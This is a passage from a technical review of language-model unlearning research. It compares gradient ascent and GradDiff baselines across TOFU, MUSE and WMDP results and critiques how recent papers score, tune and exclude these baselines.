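The model unlearns examples with negative weights and learns those with positive weights. At r = 0 the method is GA. By this definition, the model learns the normal examples only when r is negative, and the method is then GradDiff with a particular choice of retain data. If N is the total weight on the normal examples, the forget example's weight has magnitude 1 + N, which corresponds to λ = N/(1 + N). This is always below 1, so the forget term outweighs the retain term at every negative r. For example, with K = 5 and r = −4, N is 3.2 and λ is about 0.76.

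Pang and colleagues tested nine non-zero values of r on TOFU's 1% split. The table shows forget quality followed by utility. The smoothed GA results use the r that gave the highest forget quality, with ties broken by higher utility.

| Model (utility before unlearning) | GA | GradDiff | Smoothed GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (0.624) | 0.007, 0.599 | 0.007, 0.600 | 0.007, 0.603 (r = −0.4) |
| OPT-2.7B (0.511) | 0.054, 0.485 | 0.097, 0.483 | 0.405, 0.475 (r = −8) |
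| Phi-1.5 (0.520) | 0.054, 0.506 | 0.029, 0.512 | 0.097, 0.512 (r = −2) |

GA lost less than 0.03 of utility on each model, so smoothing had no collapse to prevent. On Llama-2-7B, all nine values of r gave slightly higher utility than GA, including the positive values at which the model should unlearn the normal examples. These small gains therefore can't be credited to learning from normal data. The gain in forget quality on OPT-2.7B is larger, but it is the best of nine settings and was measured on only 40 forget questions. The researchers also derive a formula for the best r, but the sign of r flips between two steps of the derivation, so the formula is unreliable.

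Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, propose to avoid ascent by first making the model memorise the forget set more strongly. They train with ordinary descent on the forget set plus a penalty for drifting from the original predictions on the retain set. They then move the weights in the opposite direction from the original model:

forget weights = original weights + α × (original weights − memorising weights)

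This method is similar to gradient ascent. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights. A single plain descent step with learning rate η gives memorising weights of θ − ηg, and the formula turns this into θ + αηg, which is the same as one GA step with a learning rate of αη. The retain penalty does not affect this first step because its gradient is zero before the model has drifted.

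The methods differ as training continues. Memorisation makes the forget answers more probable, so its gradient shrinks and the weights change more slowly. The formula then multiplies the limited distance they have moved by α, whereas GA keeps taking nearly full-size steps. Choosing α is much like choosing when to stop GA. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8.

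Huang and colleagues prove that descent avoids collapse under certain assumptions, including a loss with a lower bound. The proof covers the memorising model, which is trained by descent, but not the forget model, which lies on the other side of the original model. In one experiment, GradDiff, which they label "GA", damages the model at every weight on the forget loss, while descent stays stable. But the model has already memorised the forget set, so descent on it has little left to change. The comparison confirms that ascent is more disruptive, but the descent run does not unlearn anything.

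In the main comparison, GA again did not collapse. Its utility on Llama-2-7B was 0.633, compared with 0.635 before unlearning and 0.650 for memorisation at α = 4. Phi-1.5's forget quality before unlearning was 0.0013, the same as in the smoothed GA experiments, which suggests that these scores also come from the 1% split. An older version of the extrapolation, without the retain penalty, kept a utility of 0.634. These results suggest that memorising first is workable, but testing whether it prevents collapse would require a forget set on which GA collapses.

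### When a fading push stops too soon

A forget loss whose gradient shrinks as the forgotten answer becomes improbable may also stop having much effect before the content is gone. Yin and colleagues raise this objection to losses such as NPO and JensUn because nearly all the unlearned models they measured still favoured the correct tokens more than a retrained model does. Further training on a small part of the forget set could bring back much of the rest. The shrinking gradient can't be the only reason the preference remains, since GradDiff's forget gradient does not shrink this way and its models also favoured the correct tokens more than the retrained model did at two of three model sizes.

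Their remedy is a forget loss that keeps pushing until the model reaches the retrained reference. For each token, let m be the model's answer margin and m_ref the retrained model's margin. The loss is the average over tokens of

(1/κ) × log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

with κ = 5. This anchored hinge loss is bounded below by 0. The margin equals the correct token's logit minus that of the most likely wrong token, because the softmax's denominator cancels, so the gradient on the logits has a length of √2 multiplied by

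1/(1 + exp(−κ(m − m_ref)))

This factor depends on how far the margin is above or below the reference, not on how improbable the token already is. It is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the reference, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.007 when the margin is 1 below. A token with a probability of one in a thousand still gets nearly the full push if the retrained model's margin is lower.

Yin and colleagues took models already unlearned by 14 other methods and trained them further with the hinge. They kept each method's own forget and retain terms and added a penalty for drifting from the retrained model's predictions on a general instruction dataset, so the experiment tests the hinge together with these terms. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the average of the four forgetting measures fell from 0.40 to 0.06. After further training on some of the forget set, word overlap with the remaining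 forgotten answers averaged 0.18, compared with 0.41 without the hinge.

But this greatly reduced utility, from an average of 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluator scored both sets of models. The main results table shows a drop from 0.44 to 0.11, which is exaggerated because the starting scores come from a different evaluator. Thirteen of the 14 models lost utility under either comparison.

The hinge also overshot its target, leaving margins an average of 31 below the reference, and 91 below it for the model that began with GradDiff. GradDiff's own forget term, which kept running and does not fade, may explain part of that gap, but the JensUn model ended 73 below the reference even though its forget term does fade. Only two of the 14 models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, although none had passed before. On average, an observer could still tell forgotten examples from unseen ones about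 as well as before, because unusually low confidence also marks an example as forgotten.

Most of the larger models kept their general knowledge despite the drop in utility. At the two larger sizes, 11 of the 14 models stayed within 0.03 of their earlier scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. At the smallest size, three fell towards chance. In an ablation, adding the penalty on general instructions raised utility from 0.09 with the hinge alone to 0.15. Yin and colleagues attribute part of the remaining drop in utility to pressure on tokens that did not need it, which more selective weighting can reduce, and the rest to pushing the margins below the reference at all.

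## Final scores of the two baselines on public benchmarks

Papers that propose a new forget loss usually report GA and GradDiff scores next to their own. Because a score depends on the training settings, checkpoint and metric as well as the method, the most useful results are those where both baselines were run under the same protocol.

### Both baselines under one protocol

Pang and colleagues did this on TOFU's 1% split, and two later papers cover larger forget sets and other benchmarks. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests GA and GradDiff on TOFU and on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, in which a model has to forget news articles or books.

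The table below lists each score as a pair, with GA first and GradDiff second. For TOFU, the forget score is forget quality and the utility score is model utility. For MUSE, both scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, on questions about the forgotten text for the forget score and about the retained text for the utility score. For WMDP, the forget score is accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and the utility score is accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

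| Benchmark | Model | Forget score | Utility before | Utility after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1% | Llama-2-7B | 0.007, 0.007 | 0.62 | 0.60, 0.60 | Pang and colleagues |
| TOFU 5% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for both | 0.63 | 0, 0 | Ju and colleagues |
| TOFU 10% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for both | 0.63 | 0, 0 | Ju and colleagues |
| TOFU 10% | Llama-2-7B | −50, −51 (logarithms) | 0.59 | 0, 0.51 | Li and colleagues |
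| TOFU 10% | Gemma-2-2B | −74, −74 (logarithms) | 0.55 | 0, 0.49 | Li and colleagues |
| MUSE News | Llama-2-7B | 0, 0.12 | 0.35 | 0, 0.18 | Li and colleagues |
| MUSE Books | ICLM-7B | 0, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0, 0.24 | Li and colleagues |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | 27.3%, 29.9% | 58.1% | 24.7%, 57.5% | Li and colleagues |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | 26.6%, 24.6% | 57.7% | 23.0%, 25.5% | Ju and colleagues |
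| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | 24.0%, 24.0% | 57.7% | 26.9%, 26.9% | Ju and colleagues |

GA destroyed the model's utility everywhere except on the 1% split. GradDiff's results are much less consistent. It kept at least some utility in all five of Li and colleagues' tests but almost none in Ju and colleagues' four. Their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions are the hardest to reconcile, because both groups used the same model. GradDiff left general knowledge almost untouched in Li and colleagues' test but reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing in Ju and colleagues' test. The objective has the same form in both, so the difference probably comes from the training settings.

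Li and colleagues trained on TOFU with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for five epochs, with eight examples per update. On the 10% split, this comes to about 250 updates, which is twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used, and the learning rate is ten times their peak. Ju and colleagues ran the baselines with the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared code library for training and scoring unlearning methods. Neither group describes choosing the best checkpoint for a baseline, so the scores appear to come from the end of training. Both groups tried several settings of their own method but only one of each baseline, so the baselines might have scored better with equal tuning.

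Li and colleagues' TOFU results also need some caution. One of their measures averages four scores that cannot exceed 1, but their table lists it as 1.44 for GradDiff on Llama-2-7B. That value must be wrong, though the utility scores may still be right.

### How a broken model scores

A model that produces only nonsense can score almost perfectly on measures of suppression, because it can't reproduce the forgotten answers, and still get the worst possible score on measures of retained knowledge. In Ju and colleagues' run on TOFU's 5% split, GradDiff left the model unable to answer anything. Extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.96 to 0.03, and word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.

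The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Yin and colleagues tested 14 methods on Llama-3.2-1B. PDU had by far the best average on four forgetting measures, at 0.024, but its model utility was zero.

Word overlap is also misleading when researchers assume that lower is always better. A retrained model still answers questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences that share ordinary words with the correct answers. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the retrained Llama-2-7B had an overlap of 0.41 on the forget set. GA scored 0.48 and GradDiff 0.49, while a baseline that trains the model to refuse scored 0.18. Pang and colleagues say that a score closer to the retrained model's is better, which ranks GA and GradDiff above the refusal baseline, but they mark lower scores as better in their results table, which reverses that ranking.

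WMDP has a similar weakness, because its target is the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing, and a broken model also scores about that. In Ju and colleagues' runs, GA and GradDiff both scored 24.0% on the biology questions, so on that measure alone they look close to ideal. The two models also had identical scores, to four decimal places, on MMLU and on a set of related biology subjects, which could happen if both answered every question with the same letter. Only the MMLU score shows that they had lost much more than hazardous knowledge.

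Comparison with the retrained reference usually penalises a broken model. TOFU's forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for GA and GradDiff in Ju and colleagues' runs, far below the original model's 7 × 10⁻¹³ on the 5% split. It is possible to work out what this number means. If two samples of n values do not overlap at all, the exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of

2 / (number of ways to choose n items from 2n)

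The 5% split has 200 questions, for which the formula gives 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, exactly the value in their table. This is the lowest possible score, and it means that the broken model's truth ratios were either all higher or all lower than every truth ratio of the retrained model. Ju and colleagues report the same value for the 10% split. That split has 400 questions, which would give a minimum of about 10⁻²³⁹, so they may have used only half of them.

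Maini and colleagues warned that some gibberish can escape the forget-quality penalty, and in Li and colleagues' results the penalty was small. On Llama-2-7B, the logarithm of forget quality fell from −46.9 to −50.3 with GA and to −51.2 with GradDiff. Both methods left the model slightly further from the reference model than it was before unlearning, although GradDiff preserved most of the model's utility.

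Privacy tests can favour the broken GA model over the working GradDiff model. Li and colleagues averaged the success of three attacks meant to distinguish forgotten text from text the model has never seen, where 0.5 is chance and therefore ideal. On Llama-2-7B, GA scored 0.45, close to the retrained model's 0.47, while GradDiff scored 0.08. A score of 0.08 is as useful to an attacker as 0.92, because the attacker can reverse every guess. GradDiff probably scores so low because it makes the model unusually unconfident about the forgotten answers in particular, whereas GA makes it unconfident about almost everything. On Gemma-2-2B, GA scored only 0.27, so a broken model does not always pass this test.

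TOFU's utility score catches most failures because it is a harmonic mean of nine components and falls to zero when any one of them does. But a model with fairly high utility may no longer write normally. Li and colleagues also measured fluency with a classifier that detects gibberish. On Llama-2-7B, the fluency score fell from 0.87 to 0.27 after GradDiff, while utility fell only from 0.59 to 0.51. Readable text can also be useless as an answer. On MUSE News, GA scored 0.61 for fluency and GradDiff 0.14, but GA's model scored zero on the questions about retained text.

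### GradDiff at three model sizes

The best evidence on whether GradDiff behaves the same way in larger models comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested it on TOFU's 10% split with three Llama 3 models. The table also includes CRNPO, the NPO variant that removed the least, to show roughly what a nearly unchanged model scores.

| Model size | GradDiff utility | CRNPO utility | GradDiff's margin minus the reference's | GradDiff on MMLU (before unlearning) |
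|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.470 | 0.592 | +1.7 | 0.469 (0.480) |
| 3B | 0.315 | 0.352 | +2.6 | 0.612 (0.616) |
| 8B | 0.001 | 0.097 | −0.5 | 0.659 (0.670) |

GradDiff's utility scores fall steadily as the model grows, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from different evaluators. The 1B score is from OpenUnlearning's official evaluator. The other two appear to come from Yin and colleagues' own evaluator, on which the fourteen 1B models averaged 0.27, compared with 0.44 on the official one.

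Nearly every method also scores low at 8B, with an average of about 0.09 across the 13 methods in that table and a best score of 0.148. CRNPO's 0.097 cannot indicate serious damage, since that model retained most of the forget set and did as well on MMLU as before. The original Llama-3.1-8B has a utility of 0.63 in Ju and colleagues' tests, which follow the official protocol. Most of the drop from 0.315 to 0.001 could therefore come from how the evaluator scores larger models.

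Comparing GradDiff with CRNPO at the same size is safer. GradDiff's utility is 79% of CRNPO's at 1B, 89% at 3B and 1% at 8B. By this comparison, GradDiff was fairly stable in the two smaller models and failed in the largest, rather than getting gradually worse with size.

At 8B, the harmonic mean over nine components was 0.001, so at least one of them was about 0.001 or lower. Word overlap with the correct answers about real authors and world facts was at most 0.09, so the model could hardly answer questions in its own words. But its MMLU score fell by only 0.011. MMLU is multiple choice and only requires the model to rank the given options, so the knowledge needed for that seems to have survived even though the model could no longer write it out.

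Ju and colleagues also found a GradDiff utility of zero with Llama-3.1-8B on this split, which supports the result. Their model seems more badly damaged, though. Its extraction strength on the forget set was zero, whereas Yin and colleagues' four forgetting measures still averaged 0.317 at 8B, close to the 0.357 at 1B. A utility of zero can therefore mean that a model has lost nearly everything or that it mainly has trouble producing text.

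The margins add to the evidence that GradDiff is unpredictable. By this measure, GradDiff stopped well short of the retrained model at 1B and 3B and slightly overshot it at 8B. One would expect this if the retain term only sometimes balances the ascent, but three runs cannot establish a trend. Yin and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random seeds only at 1B.

Even the 1B model was damaged. Asked for the full name of an author born in Taipei, it replied "Chen Wei. Answer Chen Wei. Year Published 2018". The name was wrong, as intended, but the model also repeated it and added a publication year that the question hadn't asked for. After brief retraining on 20 other forget examples, the model gave the original answer word for word, so it still contained the information.

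Yin and colleagues also ran GradDiff on Phi-3.5-mini, which is from a different model family. Its utility was 0.089, close to the average of 0.098 for all 14 methods, so GradDiff did no unusual damage. But its forgetting average was 0.549, far higher than in the Llama models, which means it removed little of the targeted information.

### What the scores depend on

The size of the forget set appears to affect utility a great deal. Pang and colleagues found almost no loss of utility on TOFU's 1% split with either baseline, whereas utility after GA was zero in every 10% run in the table above. Ji and colleagues saw a similar decline across the three splits under a single protocol. Yin and colleagues' smallest model fits this pattern on the easier splits, where its utility after GradDiff was 0.282 (1%) and 0.291 (5%), slightly higher than after CRNPO on both.

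But a larger forget set usually also means longer training, because researchers tend to fix the number of epochs. A set with ten times as many examples then gets about ten times as many updates. Zhang and colleagues saw both baselines deteriorate on the 1% split after the sixth update, which suggests that the number of updates explains part of the effect. Separating the effect of set size from that of training length would require running the same number of updates on forget sets of different sizes.

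A run with a larger learning rate can still have higher utility at the reported checkpoint. With Llama-2-7B on the 10% split, Li and colleagues' GradDiff run ended with a utility of 0.51. Ji and colleagues' run had a utility of 0.17, even though its peak learning rate was ten times lower and it used about half as many updates. Ji and colleagues reported the epoch with the best forget quality, which may not be the epoch with the best utility. The two runs may also have weighted the forget and retain terms differently. Li and colleagues' formula for GradDiff has a separate weight on each term, but they do not list the values they used.

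The clearest evidence about the retain term comes from Ju and colleagues' experiments with their own method, NSRU. NSRU combines all of GradDiff, with λ = 0.5, with a term that trains the model to give a prepared safe answer to each forget question, and with a restriction on how the weights can change.

NSRU trains LoRA adapters. Before training, Ju and colleagues record the inputs that each adapted layer receives on the retain examples, and find up to 128 directions that account for most of their variation from zero. If h is a layer's input and the columns of U are these directions, the adapter receives only

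h − UUᵀh

This is the part of the input outside the retained directions. If a retain example's input lies entirely within those directions, the adapter receives zero and cannot change the layer's output for that example. Ascent then has to use features that the retain inputs lack, much as in the two-example model, where each example had its own weight.

Removing one part of NSRU at a time on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

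| Training | Model utility | Word overlap, retained authors | Extraction strength, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, default settings | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| NSRU | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0 |
| NSRU without safe answers | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0 |
| NSRU without the restriction | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0 |
| NSRU without the retain term | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| NSRU without ascent | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

NSRU without safe answers is GradDiff trained through restricted adapters. It kept a utility of 0.60 with half the retain weight λ that Maini and colleagues used, while GradDiff with default settings scored zero. So neither the objective nor too small a λ makes the zero in the main results inevitable. The retain term was still essential, since utility fell to zero without it even with the adapters restricted.

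What prevented the collapse is less clear. NSRU without the restriction also kept its utility, but it still used the safe answers, and both versions trained adapters for 300 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Running GradDiff with ordinary adapters at these settings would have isolated the effect of the restriction, but Ju and colleagues did not do this. Ordinary adapters are not always enough, since the model in Garg and colleagues' GradDiff run with LoRA lost much of its utility.

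GradDiff with restricted adapters avoided the collapse but still did not come close to the retrained reference. Its forget quality was again the lowest possible, 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹. It behaved almost normally on retained authors, but its truth ratios for forgotten authors did not overlap with the reference's at all. This fits with a forget term that keeps lowering the answer's probability long after the answer has become improbable.

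Overlap between the two sets affects which abilities decline. When Li and colleagues used GradDiff to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell very little on MMLU as a whole, and only from 50% to 49% on college computer science. It fell from 65% to 37% on MMLU's computer security questions, which are harmless but cover the subject closest to the forgotten material. An average over many subjects can hide large drops in a few of them.

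This suggests choosing retain data that resemble the forget set, which also made unlearning less sensitive to hyperparameters in the Yi-6B experiments. Default settings are still unreliable for GradDiff, since Zephyr-7B gave the opposite results. To score GradDiff fairly, researchers would need to search over the learning rate, λ and the number of updates, with as many trials as they gave their own method.

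## Which comparisons leave gradient ascent out, and on what grounds

GA would need the same search over settings as GradDiff to get a fair score, but some researchers evaluate GradDiff and leave GA out. Yin and colleagues do this and explain their reasons in an appendix.

### The reasons given for a panel of fourteen methods

The panel contains three methods that Yin and colleagues call gradient-based: GradDiff, PDU, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of forget text towards a random vector. Nine others are NPO and its variants, and the last two are UNDIAL and JensUn. The main text mentions that GA gets separate treatment, and the appendix gives four reasons:

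- GA's objective is unbounded below.
- It has no stationary point.
- It has no retain term and no anchor, meaning a fixed model or target that limits how far training goes.
- In their experiment, GA reduced model utility to 0.000 and left the model producing noise.

They conclude that GA is "a degenerate boundary case, not a method", and use it only to illustrate what unchecked ascent does.

The first two reasons for leaving out GA do not clearly separate it from GradDiff, which stays in the panel. The retain term does not in general give GradDiff's objective a lowest value, and Yin and colleagues only assume that it creates a stationary point. The lack of an anchor doesn't separate the two methods either, because GradDiff has none. SimNPO, which is also in the panel, drops the original model that NPO uses for comparison.

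According to the same appendix, the two methods act on the forgotten answer in the same way. That leaves two possible grounds for treating them differently: the missing retain term and the collapse.

### The best forgetting scores from a useless model

The evidence for the collapse comes from an ablation of Margin Calibration, the name that Yin and colleagues give to their further training of unlearned models with the anchored hinge loss. The ablation compares it with simpler kinds of further training, one of which is GA. All the runs use Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split:

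| Further training | Starting models | Margin minus the reference's | Word overlap, forget set | Word overlap after relearning | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | −70.58 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| Hinge on the forget set only | 5 | −26.28 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.091 |
| Hinge on both sets | 5 | −34.67 | 0.106 | 0.173 | 0.080 |
| Margin Calibration | 5 | −27.29 | 0.066 | 0.184 | 0.149 |

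Relearning again means brief fine-tuning on 20 forget examples. GA has the lowest, and therefore best, score in all three forgetting columns, but its utility is zero. A program that answered every question with a question mark would also get GA's perfect word-overlap score of 0.000.

The GA model's relearning score suggests that it could hardly write a normal sentence even after the extra training. Word overlap also counts ordinary words, which is why even a retrained Llama-2-7B scored 0.41 in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The GA model's score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the knowledge is gone for good.

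In the main results table, gradient ascent (GA) would look far better than the existing methods to anyone who read only the forgetting columns. GA scores 0.040 after relearning, where lower is better, while the fourteen existing methods score between 0.342 and 0.579. Its score is less than an eighth of the best of theirs, and it would also beat 12 of the 14 models trained with Margin Calibration.

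However, the row is not a standard GA baseline, because this GA run started from a model that had already been unlearned with another method, whereas the fourteen methods in the panel started from the model fine-tuned on all of TOFU. The run also covers only one of the five planned starting models, and the table doesn't list which one. The starting model matters because Margin Calibration's relearning scores range from 0.025 on the model unlearned with SimNPO to 0.282 on the one unlearned with UNDIAL. If GA started from the SimNPO model, Margin Calibration did better than GA on that model, even though its average across the five is worse.

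Yin and colleagues also write that GA's margins go to minus infinity. The finished GA model's margin was 70.58 below the retrained reference's, which is very low but not unusual in their results. Margin Calibration left the 8-billion-parameter GradDiff model's margin 247 below the reference's. A very low margin is therefore not a reason to treat GA differently from the other methods.

### Whether collapse was the criterion

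Zero utility alone does not disqualify a method, because the panel excludes GA but keeps two other results with utility at or near zero. PDU's utility at 1 billion parameters is 0.000, the same as GA's. GradDiff scored 0.001 at 8 billion, and Yin and colleagues describe that model as "degenerate in the same sense as GradAscent". The GradDiff result counts as the one exception to the margin cliff.

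One could argue that GA deserves different treatment because it does deeper damage. PDU's model still scored 0.463 on MMLU, compared with 0.480 before unlearning, and GradDiff's 8-billion-parameter model also lost very little there. After relearning on 20 examples, PDU's word overlap rose to 0.428, so it regained much of its ability to answer, while the GA model recovered almost nothing. An MMLU score would have shown more directly whether the GA model had lost its general knowledge or only its ability to write, but Yin and colleagues don't report one.

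But this stricter criterion would also exclude some of the results for Margin Calibration. The model that began with RMU ended with a utility of 0.000, an MMLU score of 0.268, which is close to guessing, and a relearning score of 0.029. By these measures it is about as broken as the GA model, yet it counts as a win for Margin Calibration on forgetting and relearning. In a larger set of experiments, covering other model sizes, forget sets and benchmarks, all 97 comparisons count as wins on forgetting and relearning. In at least eight of those, the winning model had a utility of 0.000.

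GradDiff, like GA, can produce noise. After Margin Calibration, the GradDiff model answered a question about the author born in Taipei with only a string of question marks and apostrophes. Yin and colleagues report all of this and name reduced utility as the main drawback of their method, but their results show that they did not leave out every model that collapsed.

### The retain term as the dividing line

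The missing retain term is a more consistent reason to exclude GA. The margin cliff theorem covers only objectives with a retain term, so it doesn't apply to GA. Excluding methods without a retain term is a rule one can apply before running any experiment, because it depends only on the objective. It also explains why PDU and GradDiff stay in the panel however badly they perform. Yin and colleagues mention the missing retain term among their reasons, and their case would be stronger if it were the only one.

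Excluding GA also limits what the results can show. If the panel had included GA at all three sizes and GA had ended below the reference's margin each time, the margin cliff would have held in 41 of 45 cases (91%) instead of 41 of 42 (98%). The 91% is hypothetical, since GA ran at only one size and from an already unlearned starting point. The result would also depend on when training stopped, because GA lowers the margin gradually from a high starting value, so a short enough run would end above the reference like the others.

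Still, GA is the most obvious potential exception to the pattern, so readers need to know it is missing. The abstract refers to fourteen methods from the "gradient, preference, and distillation families" without mentioning GA, and readers could easily assume the gradient family includes it. The appendix and the sentence in the main text prevent that misunderstanding, as does the conclusion, which limits the finding to unlearning with a retain term.

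Leaving GA out does not make all of the results look better. GA had a very low margin and very little recovery after relearning, so including it would have fitted the rank correlation of 0.91 that Yin and colleagues found between margin and recovery at the smallest size.

GA is also directly relevant to the proposed hinge loss. It is the simplest forget loss that keeps lowering the answer's probability after the answer has become improbable, so it is the natural baseline for the hinge and belongs in the ablation. The main evidence that the hinge improves on plain ascent is its utility of 0.149, against 0.000 for GA, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only one starting model, which is not named.

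### What other recent papers do

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they run GA:

| Work | Runs GA? | Runs GradDiff? | Explanation if GA is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | |
| Mavrothalassitis and colleagues | Yes | A version with alternating steps | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, with a ridge penalty | Yes | |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | |
| Ju and colleagues | Yes | Yes | |
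| Yin and colleagues | In an ablation only | Yes | An appendix with several reasons |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | None where they list their baselines |

Kim and colleagues describe GA in their review of earlier work but leave it out of their experiments, which compare their own method, TULIP, with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and LUNAR. LUNAR steers the model's internal representations towards those that lead to a refusal. TULIP has a retain term, so it makes sense to compare it with baselines that also have one, but the paper does not discuss GA's absence when it introduces the baselines.

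The purpose of the experiment helps explain why *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) leaves gradient ascent out. GRACE selects the data for unlearning but doesn't do the unlearning itself. It starts from a few examples of unwanted behaviour and searches a large mixed dataset for a forget set and a retain set. For the forget set, it looks for examples whose gradients together point in the same direction as those of the unwanted behaviour. For the retain set, it removes that direction from the gradients of the remaining examples and picks a varied selection. In one test, it had to find 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions and their answers.

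Bushipaka and colleagues pass the forget and retain sets their method selects to GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, which they call "retain-aware" methods. GA would ignore the retain set, so it could not test that half of the selection. They also note that training on the forget set alone often damages a model's general abilities. They don't present either point as a reason for excluding GA specifically, but they clearly restrict the comparison to methods that use a retain set.

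A GA run could still have helped separate the effects of the two selections in that experiment. If GradDiff does better with the selected data, the improvement could come from the forget set, the retain set or both, whereas an improvement with GA could come only from the forget set.

GA and GradDiff would not help as baselines in experiments on the choice of target vector, because neither method uses one. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forget loss plus a retain loss as a common way to set up unlearning and lists GA among the representative methods, but its experiments test how the target vector changes a model unlearned by an RMU-like method. In one experiment, steering Zephyr-7B's representations of hazardous text in a direction associated with truthful answers raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, while steering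 them in a random direction gave 38.4%.

This selection of papers is too small and unsystematic to show how common each practice is. It does show that papers leave GA out for different reasons, and that some recent papers still include it as a baseline. Treating the appendix by Yin and colleagues as a general rule that GA no longer belongs in comparisons would be a mistake.

### Arguments for and against running it

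The simplest argument for including GA is that it provides the lowest baseline, with no retain data to choose and no λ to tune. A comparison that starts with GradDiff still has a simple baseline, but a higher one.

Including GA can also help readers judge whether a test is hard enough. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, no method collapsed, including GA. Without the GA scores, a reader could have taken the high utility of their method as evidence that it prevents collapse. If GA instead fails immediately under settings where earlier researchers found it fairly stable, the learning rate may be too high for every method in the comparison.

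A GA row also makes weaknesses in the metrics easy to see. Readers who see GA get the best score in every forgetting column of the ablation have reason to be wary of less obvious cases, such as PDU.

Another reason to include GA is that Jang and colleagues, Maini and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all reported results for it, so running it on a new model lets readers compare the new results with those papers. The comparison is only rough, but a large difference would be worth investigating.

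Newer methods, such as NSRU, still contain a form of ascent. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, use a related technique to stop an AI agent from repeating a particular sequence of actions. They give the unwanted sequence a reward slightly below that of the agent's worst real attempt. Training then turns each reward into a score by subtracting the average reward of the real attempts and dividing by the spread of those rewards. The unwanted sequence therefore gets a negative score, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

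If all the real attempts earn the same reward, the spread is zero and the unwanted sequence gets a very large negative score. Shi and Wang expect an unlimited score to destabilise training, so they limit how negative it can get, to −0.1 in their worked example. A fixed negative score gives the same initial gradient as GA on that sequence, multiplied by a constant. Researchers who add safeguards of this kind could show what they achieve by including a run without them.

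One reasonable argument against including GA is that any new method looks good next to a badly tuned GA run, which may have done poorly only because the default training length was too long. A comparison with GA as its only baseline would be especially uninformative, and GradDiff is a better choice if there is room for just one.

One extreme result can also distort an average. At 1 billion parameters, the fourteen methods Yin and colleagues tested have an average margin 2.8 above the reference's. Adding the GA model from the ablation would move that average to 2.1 below the reference's. This is a good reason to exclude GA from the average, but not from the table.

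Compute time is a weaker reason for leaving GA out in this case. Yin and colleagues report that one full round of further training, evaluation and relearning attacks took about 45 minutes at 1 billion parameters, two hours at 3 billion and five hours at 8 billion. Three GA models, one at each size, would have added roughly eight hours, plus the time to train them, to a project that took about 195 hours on a single machine.

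### How to report it

The easiest solution is to put GA in a separate row below the panel, so that readers can see its result without it affecting the averages or win counts. For the row to be comparable, GA should start from the same model as the other methods and cover the same model sizes. The ablation row comes close to this but meets neither condition.

A second option is to require a minimum utility of every method, including the new one. A model below the threshold would stay in the results table but could not count as a win. GA would then need no special rule, and PDU would fail the same threshold at 1 billion parameters.

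With a utility threshold of 0.1 on TOFU's 10% split at that size, only one of the fourteen existing methods, PDU, would fail, compared with six of the fourteen models trained with Margin Calibration. Those six include the two that passed TOFU's forget-quality test, which had utilities of 0.070 and 0.040. These counts overstate the difference between the two groups, because the existing methods' scores come from an evaluator that gives higher scores.

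The threshold also has to suit the evaluator. At 8 billion parameters, a fixed limit of 0.1 would wrongly exclude CRNPO, whose low score was mostly due to the evaluator. Setting the limit as a share of the original model's score, measured with the same evaluator, would avoid this.

Whether a method passes a utility threshold also depends on how utility is measured. PDU fails on TOFU's utility score but would pass on MMLU. Kim and colleagues use a plain average instead of TOFU's harmonic mean. On the 10% split, they reported a utility of 0.79 for GradDiff with Llama-3.1-8B, while Yin and colleagues reported 0.001 for the same method and model. The training runs also differed, so the measure may explain only part of this gap, but the same threshold would mean different things in the two papers.

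Comparing methods at the same utility is the most informative option. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout every run and report how much each model had forgotten when its utility fell to, say, 90% of its original value. GA would then be scored before it collapsed, and no method could gain an advantage by destroying the model. The checkpoints would have to be close together, since GA can collapse within a few updates.

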